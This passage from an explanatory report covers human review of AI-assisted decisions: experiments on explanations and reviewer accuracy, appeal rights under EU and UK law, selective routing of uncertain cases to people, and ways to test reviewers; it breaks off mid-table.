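Reviewers' accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered highlights, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was right about 57% of the time, so none of the groups improved on it much.

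The highlights changed which recommendations people overrode. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the university's own account, reports that people who saw gendered highlights overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related ones. They were more likely to reject stereotyped recommendations in particular, both right and wrong ones. People who saw job-related highlights showed the opposite tendency. For example, they corrected fewer errors about men than people who saw no explanations.

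These shifts affected fairness, which Schoeffer and colleagues measured as the difference in error rates between men and women. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of women professors and 21.9% of men professors for teachers. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to about 10 by reducing the error for women and increasing it for men, while job-related highlights widened it. The gendered highlights therefore made decisions fairer by this measure, but people became no better at recognising who was a professor.

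The study's design probably also helped to narrow the gap. All of the AI's errors fitted stereotypes, so people who distrusted stereotyped recommendations were likely to reduce it. If the AI had made the opposite errors, the same distrust could have widened the gap.

Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the highlights were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered, though its recommendations were identical. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. A supplier could exploit this by showing reviewers only innocent-looking reasons for a biased system's outputs.

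### Do radiologists benefit from step-by-step reasoning?

Radiologists can test an explanation against more knowledge than members of the public judging biographies can. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and the others to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Everyone typed in their own diagnosis, with no time limit.

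| What the radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | Accuracy of the AI alone | Their accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

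(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. For the list of five, the table counts only the AI's first choice.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a bare diagnosis. They accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often than radiologists who saw almost no explanation (91–94% compared with 81–90%), but they followed wrong ones about as often, as the last column of the table shows. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

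The reviewers who saw step-by-step reasoning also had slightly better advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can improve its answers, and here it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. The researchers tried to separate the effect of better advice from the effect of the explanation. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They object, fairly, that this second test leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most, but the benefit of the reasoning itself remains uncertain.

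The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading format, although doctors routinely use such lists. In seven cases the AI's first diagnosis was wrong, and radiologists still followed it most of the time, even though the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of those cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. This may explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they passed over correct ones that were listed second.

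The best explanation helped the radiologists diagnose more accurately, but the AI alone was still more accurate than any group of them, so their review didn't improve on its answers.

### Written reasons and wrong predictions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model improve people's decisions. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The written explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't significantly change their accuracy.

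In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate, apparently by making people more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This helps when a system is usually right, but it doesn't make reviewers better at catching its errors.

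Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the car's photographs and from its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI's advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. When the two disagreed, seeing this didn't change what people did. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

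Results vary by task. On one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from the fewest AI errors when they saw written explanations and the most when they saw probabilities, though the differences could be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining an AI's uncertainty didn't reduce overreliance when people assessed claims. However, some participants found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence, the kind of check Fok and Weld recommend.

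### Do explanations need feedback to work?

Two recent analyses seem to conflict on whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 meta-analysis found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. It found that synergy was negative (*g* = −0.31) where people saw explanations but never learned the right answers.

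Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose people alone are right 60% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and people who see the AI's explanations 75%. Augmentation is then 15 percentage points, measured against people alone, while synergy is minus 5, measured against the AI alone. Explanations could produce both results merely by persuading people to accept a more accurate system's answers.

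The two analyses also make different comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with and without explanations, and included only generative AI. Berger and colleagues used earlier studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and compared those that gave feedback with those that didn't. Where people got both explanations and feedback, synergy averaged 0.3, though the margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.48. They attribute this result to people learning from feedback when to believe the AI's reasons.

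Neither analysis establishes cause and effect. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people more when it outperformed them. If experiments with explanations tended to use stronger AI, that alone could account for the larger gains. The analysis can't rule this out because it tested each feature of the experiments separately. In Berger and colleagues' data, only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and only 24 of the 370 measured effects came from people who had both feedback and explanations. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

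An older study did. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, ran two experiments in which a total of 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They made each prediction alone and then revised it after seeing the AI's. The researchers randomly decided who saw which features weighed most and who learned what the couple had really decided. This is how much the average error fell once people saw the AI's prediction:

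| Explanation | No feedback | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Weights of features across all couples | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Weights of features for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Explanations had no reliable effect on accuracy in statistical tests, and there was no sign that they worked better with feedback, although the largest improvements came from the two together, as Berger and colleagues would expect. Feedback alone clearly helped in the first experiment but not in the second. Participants had only ten scored cases, which may have been too few to learn from, but explanations also didn't improve accuracy in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, where everyone got feedback on 20 scored cases. These two experiments don't support the idea that feedback makes explanations useful, though it is plausible.

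### When the reviewer gets no explanation

Some reviewers see only a score. The model may be so complex that any explanation is an approximation, or the supplier may keep its method secret, as SCHUFA did with the factors and weights behind its credit scores. (Whether the applicant has a right to an explanation is a separate matter.) The reviewer of the loan refusal could still check several things:

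- **The inputs.** She can compare the data about the applicant with payslips and bank statements. This would reveal the mistake about the missed payments even if she never learned how much they counted.
- **Facts the system didn't have.** The applicant may have just started a better-paid job. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had a similar advantage.
- **Past results.** The bank can compare earlier scores with what borrowers did. This works only for the loans it granted.
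- **Test cases.** The bank can resubmit the application without the missed payments and see whether the result changes. This doesn't require any knowledge of how the model works, but a supplier would have to allow it. It shows what the refusal depended on, but not whether it was justified.

Single outcomes can mislead a reviewer, as they misled Green and Chen's participants. Ahn and colleagues found that people who had made a worse prediction by following the AI relied on it less in the next case and tended to make larger errors.

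A secret system is in one respect easier to deal with than an inherently opaque one, because the bank can negotiate for more information before it signs the contract. It should probably prioritize the inputs and error rates over the weights. In most of these experiments, people who saw no explanation were about as accurate as people who did, but a reviewer who can't see what data the system used may be unable to discover that the data is about the wrong person.

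## Does human review let people contest a decision?

Human review before a decision can make the decision more accurate, but it does not give the person affected a chance to contest it. If a bank's file mixes up two customers with the same name, the customer would spot the error immediately. The reviewer, who works from the file and usually doesn't speak to her, may never notice it. She may hear nothing until she is refused, and to challenge the refusal she needs a separate procedure that starts once she knows the result.

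### Ana's housing benefit

Suppose Ana applies for housing benefit of €400 a month, which her country pays only to people with less than €10,000 in savings. A computer system finds €14,000 in an account under her name and recommends a refusal. A benefits officer reads the whole file, sees the balance and agrees, which is the right decision on the evidence he has. But the money belongs to Ana's mother, who added Ana to the account so that Ana could pay the bills.

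To contest the refusal, Ana first has to know about it, and she won't if the notice goes unread, as many of Michigan's fraud questionnaires did. She also needs reasons. A letter saying only that she "does not meet the conditions" is almost useless to her. If it mentions €14,000 in a particular account, she can see the mistake at once.

Next, she needs a way to add facts. If the appeal form only lets her tick "I disagree", the second officer will see the same file as the first and probably reach the same conclusion. A letter from the bank would give him something new to consider. He also has to decide the claim afresh, because checking only whether his colleague followed the procedure can miss a wrong decision. Even an officer who does reconsider may stay close to the first result, as the Greek teachers did with the wrong marks.

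The second officer then needs the power to reverse the refusal. Preferably, he can also correct the record, because otherwise the system may refuse Ana again next year. Finally, he has to act in time. If he takes five months, the agency will owe her €2,000, but the money won't get her flat back if her landlord evicted her in the third month.

A review procedure can do well at every stage and still fail many people. If notice, reasons, the chance to add facts, a fresh decision, the power to reverse and a timely remedy each worked for 90% of the people who reached that stage, only about 53% of those with a good case (0.9⁶) would get a useful result.

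### What exactly can she dispute?

Ana disputes a fact, which is the easiest kind of challenge to understand. According to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, it is less clear on what grounds someone can contest a result if the algorithm did exactly what its programmers intended, or whether people can object to the use of an algorithm at all. An appeals officer could accept that the savings aren't Ana's, but he probably couldn't abolish the €10,000 limit or switch off the system.

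In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that entitles people to a fair procedure before the government takes something from them. They place procedures for contesting decisions on two scales, one from precise rules to open-ended standards and the other from mainly procedural rights to rights that are also substantive.

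A rule might give the agency 30 days to answer Ana, while a standard might require only a "suitable" process, which is harder to enforce but can adapt to unusual cases. A purely procedural right would get her a hearing, while a substantive one would also give her grounds on which to win, such as a ban on counting other people's money. If a procedural right is vague, a company can comply with it by hearing the complaint without changing anything.

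One objection to individual rights is that they leave each victim to challenge alone a fault that affects thousands of people. Kaminski and Urban want the right to contest in addition to regulation of whole systems. This seems right, because an audit of the benefits system might miss a fact about a single case, such as that an account belongs to the claimant's mother.

### Rights that begin after the decision

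Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists three separate safeguards: human intervention, a chance to express one's view, and a way to contest the decision. An agency that reopens a person's file but ignores the bank letter they sent has provided only human intervention.

Ana probably can't rely on Article 22(3). An officer read her file and could have changed the result, so the decision wasn't solely automated. Even if no officer had been involved, the agency would normally use the exception for decisions authorised by law, and Article 22(3) covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. The authorising law must then provide the safeguards. In practice, Ana would use whatever appeal her country's benefits law offers.

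The British safeguards apply more widely, because Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires them for significant solely automated decisions whether or not a contract is involved. They also include informing people about the decision. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), treats each safeguard as a separate topic, so an organisation can't assume that one covers the others.

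Under both laws, the intervention comes from the "controller", the organisation responsible for using the data, so the reviewer can be an employee of the organisation that made the decision. Neither article expressly requires an independent reviewer or suspends the decision during the challenge.

### Refused a phone contract for €10 a month

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet objected that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

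The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal. She could hardly use this information to dispute the real reasons.

An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had already told her enough. She went to court again, and an expert appointed by that court concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that, to let her verify this information, the company would have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

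The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The court considered the main purpose of the explanation to be letting people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't fully do if they don't understand the reasons for it.

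The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This would work well for Ana, who would know which fact to dispute if the agency told her that she would have qualified with savings below €10,000. But such an explanation doesn't prove that the organisation decided that way, which was CK's difficulty. The CJEU dealt with this partly by requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it gave her and the one behind the refusal. People can also use their general right of access to check whether the data about them is correct.

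Companies can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

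The ruling helps people who want to challenge a score, but it came more than five years after CK's first victory in court, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. It also concerned her right to an explanation, not whether she should have got the contract.

### Explanations in plain words

Regulators have started to turn the ruling's general standard into instructions. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines in April 2026, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Under the draft, an organisation would explain the process in general terms before the decision. If the person asked, it would also explain what data it used about them, how much weight it gave each factor and how these led to the result.

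The draft recommends a short overview that includes the person's rights, with links to more detail. It also warns against words like "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. Ana can't tell from "We may have considered your savings" whether to write to the bank. If an organisation withholds something to protect a trade secret or stop people gaming the system, it has to tell the person that the explanation is limited and why.

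Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help people like Ana because it applies even when a human was involved in the decision. It entitles them to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk system, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. It also covers only an explanation, so Ana would still need some other law to let her appeal.

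The right in Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, and it isn't in the chapter on high-risk systems that contains the postponed oversight duties. But it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, and for uses such as public benefits the chapter's main rules apply only from 2 December 2027. The right may therefore already be in force, but it would be unwise to rely on it before then.

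### How many wrong decisions do appeals correct?

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 2,000 people. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 80 decisions and 1,920 wrong refusals stand. Even a perfect appeals officer would correct only 100. If twice as many people appealed and the same share won, the agency would correct 160, so it should worry more about the 1,900 people who never appeal than about the 20 who appeal and lose.

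The success rate among appellants also doesn't reveal how often the agency is wrong overall, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose the agency refused 10,000 people in total, including the 2,000 wrong refusals. In both columns below, 80% of the wrongly refused people who appeal win, and nobody whom the agency rightly refused does:

| | Mostly people with good cases appeal | Mostly people with bad cases appeal |
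|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 2,000 wrongly refused | 100 | 20 |
| Appeals by the 8,000 rightly refused | 20 | 160 |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 16 |
| Success rate among appellants | 67% | 9% |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 20% | 20% |

If a share *q* of refusals goes to appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the error rate among all refusals is between *q* × *r* (if every unappealed refusal was right) and 1 − *q*(1 − *r*) (if every one was wrong), assuming the appeals were all decided correctly. This range is very wide when few people appeal.

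Such data can leave the share of wrong decisions very uncertain. Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health insurance to older and disabled Americans, fully or partly refused about 4.1 million requests to approve care in 2024, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of these refusals, and about 81% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore changed only about 9% of the refusals. By the formula above, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anything from 9% to 98%.

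These figures also cover all refusals, whether made by a person, a program or both, so they don't measure how well algorithms alone perform. A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because a doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal.

A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how easily people misread reversal rates on appeal. The plaintiffs alleged that the company cut off older patients' care using an algorithm with a 90% error rate. That figure was the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but the plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are right, the overall error rate could be almost anything, because they don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

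Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must let users complain about moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post. The European Commission has reported that platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions users challenged this way. Algorithms make many moderation decisions, and platforms must tell users when they used automation, but the 30% also includes decisions made by humans. Nor does the figure show that platforms moderate better than American insurers decide on care. Complaining about a deleted post takes a few clicks, so people with weak cases may be more willing to do it.

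### Why don't more people appeal?

Better explanations would help some people contest decisions, but they may not be enough. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research on people seeking affordable housing in American cities and land ownership in rural India. People needed to know why an official had turned them down, but many still couldn't act on the reason. Some were afraid to contest the decision, and others lacked access to legal knowledge.

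The researchers also question whether human review is enough to make decisions accountable. Lawyers and NGO workers often had to help people through the process. Ana may need someone to tell her which letter to request from the bank, or to reassure her that an appeal won't endanger her other benefits. The researchers suggest that agencies should do more to prevent wrong refusals, which would also help people who never appeal.

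The study was qualitative, so it can identify obstacles but can't show what share of missing appeals each explains. It also covered public services in general, not only algorithmic decisions, though fear and a lack of legal help probably don't depend much on whether a computer was involved.

### Is it the human or the appeal that seems fair?

The experiments on trust described earlier mostly measured whether people like having a human involved. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested human oversight and the right to appeal separately in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 people descriptions of a fictitious loan process, with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The loan was for a holiday in some versions and a home in others.

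In a study of loan decisions with 267 participants, the right to contest made people rate the procedure as fairer, and explanations made them rate the information as fairer. Neither human oversight nor the purpose of the loan had a detectable effect on either rating, though with so few participants the study could have missed a small effect. The results are some evidence that a bank that wants its process to seem fair should offer an appeal and not rely on telling customers that somebody checks the algorithm.

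In exploratory analyses, Yurrita and colleagues found that human oversight may make a process seem less consistent and more biased. People could also feel that they had little voice or influence over the outcome even when they could appeal. That is reasonable, since being able to appeal doesn't mean that anyone will listen. The evidence from other studies is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite research by Kristen Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs tested made decisions seem fairer, and a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees saw some decisions as procedurally fairer when a human and an algorithm made them together.

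When people appeal, they generally prefer a human reviewer. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that this is because a human seems easier to influence, which gives people a better chance of the result they want. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because they could influence her and make sure she understood.

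Influencing a reviewer can make a decision more or less accurate. Ana wants to influence the officer with a true fact about her mother's savings, and a good appeal should let her. But another applicant might sway him with a better vocabulary or a sadder story, even if the refusal was right. If people prefer human reviewers partly because they hope to sway them, their preference isn't evidence that human reviewers correct more errors.

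People don't always prefer a human to make the first decision. In the survey behind Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, respondents chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time, though they chose a human more often as the stakes rose. Who the human is also seems to matter. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that, of the characteristics they tested, only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and principled she seemed. The profile affected perceived fairness through her apparent ability and integrity.

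### Could a second algorithm hear the appeal?

People who ask for human review don't always consider the alternatives. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that few asked whether existing appeal processes would suit algorithmic decisions. Those processes developed in response to human errors and biases. An officer who is good at spotting a colleague's tiredness or prejudice may be much worse at spotting that a database merged two people's records.

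The paper gives several possible reasons for preferring human review, including dignity and distrust of algorithms. Another is that computers at the time couldn't solve problems within their own systems. That reason is weaker now, since AI finds and fixes many faults in software. An AI reviewer could also answer Ana in minutes, which might let her keep her flat.

But a second algorithm helps only if it can correct the first one's errors. If it reads the same bank records, it will also find €14,000 in Ana's name, however capable it is. It would need to accept her letter from the bank, judge whether the letter is genuine and give it enough weight. Current language models can read such a letter easily, but none of the studies of appeals described here tested experimentally whether they would judge these letters better than a benefits officer.

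Tennis already uses algorithms to review human decisions. Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras and software, can check an umpire's call faster and more accurately than a human reviewer could. This works because the ball landed either in or out, and the cameras provide new evidence of where it landed. Ana's appeal is partly similar, since the money either is or isn't her mother's, but an appeal about whether someone is too ill to work is much less so.

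*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) points out that correcting a decision afterwards may not remove the costs of the original mistake. For instance, a tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball out has already stopped the rally by the time Hawk-Eye corrects the call. The paper also argues that accurate review can change how people make the first decision, leading to fewer errors of one kind and more of another. A benefits officer who expected an appeal to catch wrongful refusals might refuse more doubtful claims, which would harm people who don't appeal. The tennis data can't show whether people respond to algorithmic review in particular or to any review.

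European law limits how far an organisation can automate reviews. Where Article 22(3) applies, people can insist on human intervention, so a second algorithm can't be the only reviewer. The Digital Services Act likewise forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. An agency could still let an algorithm grant the appeals that are clearly right and pass the rest to an officer, since people like Ana would probably not object to a machine deciding in their favour.

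## Which ways of organising review work better?

A benefits officer who reads every file spends most of her time on decisions the system got right. Her agency could give her only the doubtful files, change what she sees on her screen, check her work or redesign her job. Of these options, giving reviewers only the doubtful cases has the best evidence, though most of that evidence comes from one online experiment with members of the public.

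### Sending people only the uncertain cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) works out which cases a person should decide. Suppose an AI estimates the probability *x* that a statement is true, and its estimates are calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements rated at *x* that people get right after seeing the AI's estimate. The organisation should automate a case if the AI's probability of being right is higher than *V*(*x*), and otherwise send it to a person.

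Automating some cases under this rule helps only because real reviewers depart from the AI when they shouldn't. A perfectly rational reviewer wouldn't need the rule, because she could copy the AI whenever she had nothing to add and so, on average, would do at least as well as it does.

To estimate *V*(*x*), the researchers asked 1,501 Americans to judge statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw estimates from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves and earned more for accurate answers. When the AI gave a statement a 57% chance of being true, people were right about 64% of the time, better than the AI's 57%. When it gave 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done better to copy it. People beat the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, so the researchers automated everything else and tested the result on new participants:

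| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Selective review was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people review every statement. It also took less of their time, about 20 seconds per statement instead of 45, counting automated statements as zero. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases made almost no difference, which makes sense, since an estimate near 50% gives them little information.

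When people reviewed every statement, they spent about 40% less time on those the AI rated certain to be true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort reduced accuracy only slightly. Overconfidence mattered more. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists whom Agarwal and Moehring studied earlier weren't overconfident, but they gave the AI too little weight. A training course that suits one group of reviewers might therefore not help another.

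People have less to do when the AI is more accurate. The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Having people review everything would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Even the small gain may be an overestimate, because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database.

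The main drawback of selective review is that people get no human review when the AI is confident but wrong. This would probably happen to the loan applicant whose file contained another customer's missed payments, because the system was 87% sure. Decisions in such cases would also be solely automated, so the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions would apply. The organisation needs enough cases with known answers to calibrate the system and estimate *V*(*x*), and it needs to recheck both when the system or the applicants change. If some errors are worse than others, it can adjust the rule, for example by having a person review every refusal that could lead to someone losing their home.

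Agarwal and colleagues say that their approach extends to decisions with more than two options. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes another method for such decisions, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides; otherwise, a person picks from the set. The method has improved accuracy in some tasks, though lists can mislead reviewers, as with the radiologists who followed the first of five suggested diagnoses.

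Selective review may also make the job more bearable. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops studied how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach caught the most errors.

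### A traffic light for the AI's advice

Doctors can't always leave cases to a machine just because it is confident about them, so some researchers have tried to get doctors to check more carefully the cases that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. As in Qazi's earlier trial, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

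Doctors in one randomly chosen group also got a nudge, a prompt meant to influence their decisions without restricting them. They saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Qazi and colleagues found that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the recommendations alone. Planted errors had lowered scores by about 14 points in the earlier trial, so the nudge might undo roughly half of the damage, but this comparison is loose because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

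It is debatable whether this is a nudge, because the traffic light is a second opinion from three other AIs. Doctors may have thought harder about cases with a bad rating, or they may simply have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. Giving some doctors misleading lights would help to distinguish these explanations. The planted errors may also have made the method look more effective than it is, because ChatGPT didn't make them. Other models might easily spot an error that a researcher had inserted but miss one that all language models tend to make.

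Even a good warning light will raise many false alarms if the system it rates is usually right. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the light turns red for 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The light will turn red 170 times, for 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones. A red light is then a good reason to look closely, but a doctor who overrode the system at every red light would make slightly more mistakes than she fixed. She would also have little reason to look closely at the 20 wrong answers with a green light.

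The extra models cost little compared with a doctor's time. A simpler approach is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. This reduced deference to the AI in the experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, but it didn't improve diagnosis in the heart-sound study.

### Help that changes with the reviewer's trust

A warning that helps a reviewer who trusts the AI too much could lead a sceptical reviewer to make worse decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore varied the AI's help according to how much each person trusted it at that moment. Doctors diagnosed patients, and members of the public with degrees answered school science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer, saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

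When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high, compared with 8% if their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of wrong advice people accepted to the share of correct advice they rejected. They report that it fell by 9% to 38% at moments of low trust, depending on the version of the experiment, and by 19% to 36% at moments of high trust. Part of the benefit at low trust may have come from the 15 seconds people had to wait before answering when they got supporting reasons.

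A forced pause of 10 seconds also reduced overreliance among people with high trust, at least on the science questions. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust. Always giving everyone supporting reasons worked less well than giving them selectively, and made the doctors less accurate.

Srinivasan and Thomason got similar results when they replaced the simulated AI with a small language model. At moments of low or high trust, people's accuracy on the science questions rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

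This method would be hard to use in a benefits office. Participants reported their trust after every case and learned the right answer immediately, while a benefits officer may never learn it. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record, but couldn't do so reliably. The experiments also had only 20 to 30 people in each condition.

The method also treats high trust as a problem, though it may be justified. If a system is right 99% of the time, reasons for doubt will mostly appear beside correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that future versions compare people's trust with how much is warranted. They also recommend telling people that the AI is tracking their trust. That seems essential, since a reviewer should know that she gets more arguments for the system's answers whenever she becomes sceptical.

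### Checking the reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch suggests keeping reviewers of automated decisions alert with tests like those given to staff who screen bags by X-ray. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to the X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well doctors review AI output, but the idea of using them routinely at work comes from security screening.

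Planted errors give reviewers practice when real errors are rare. If a system is wrong in one case out of 100 and the agency adds two planted errors, reviewers see three times as many errors. The agency can also measure their correction rate, because it knows which outputs are wrong. But ten planted errors are too few to measure one person's rate precisely, since a reviewer who catches six of them could easily have a true rate of 40% or 80%.

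Reviewers lose time on the fake files, and the agency must make sure none of them takes effect. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the measured correction rate will overstate how often reviewers correct real errors. Reviewers who know about the tests may also grow suspicious of correct outputs, so the agency should include some files with outputs it knows are correct and measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

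Another check is a second reviewer. The TechDispatch distinguishes between a second person who confirms or challenges the first person's decision and two people who judge separately, without knowing each other's answer. Separate judgments prevent the second reviewer from anchoring on the first, but the agency then needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and each reviewer corrects 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs:

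| Rule | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
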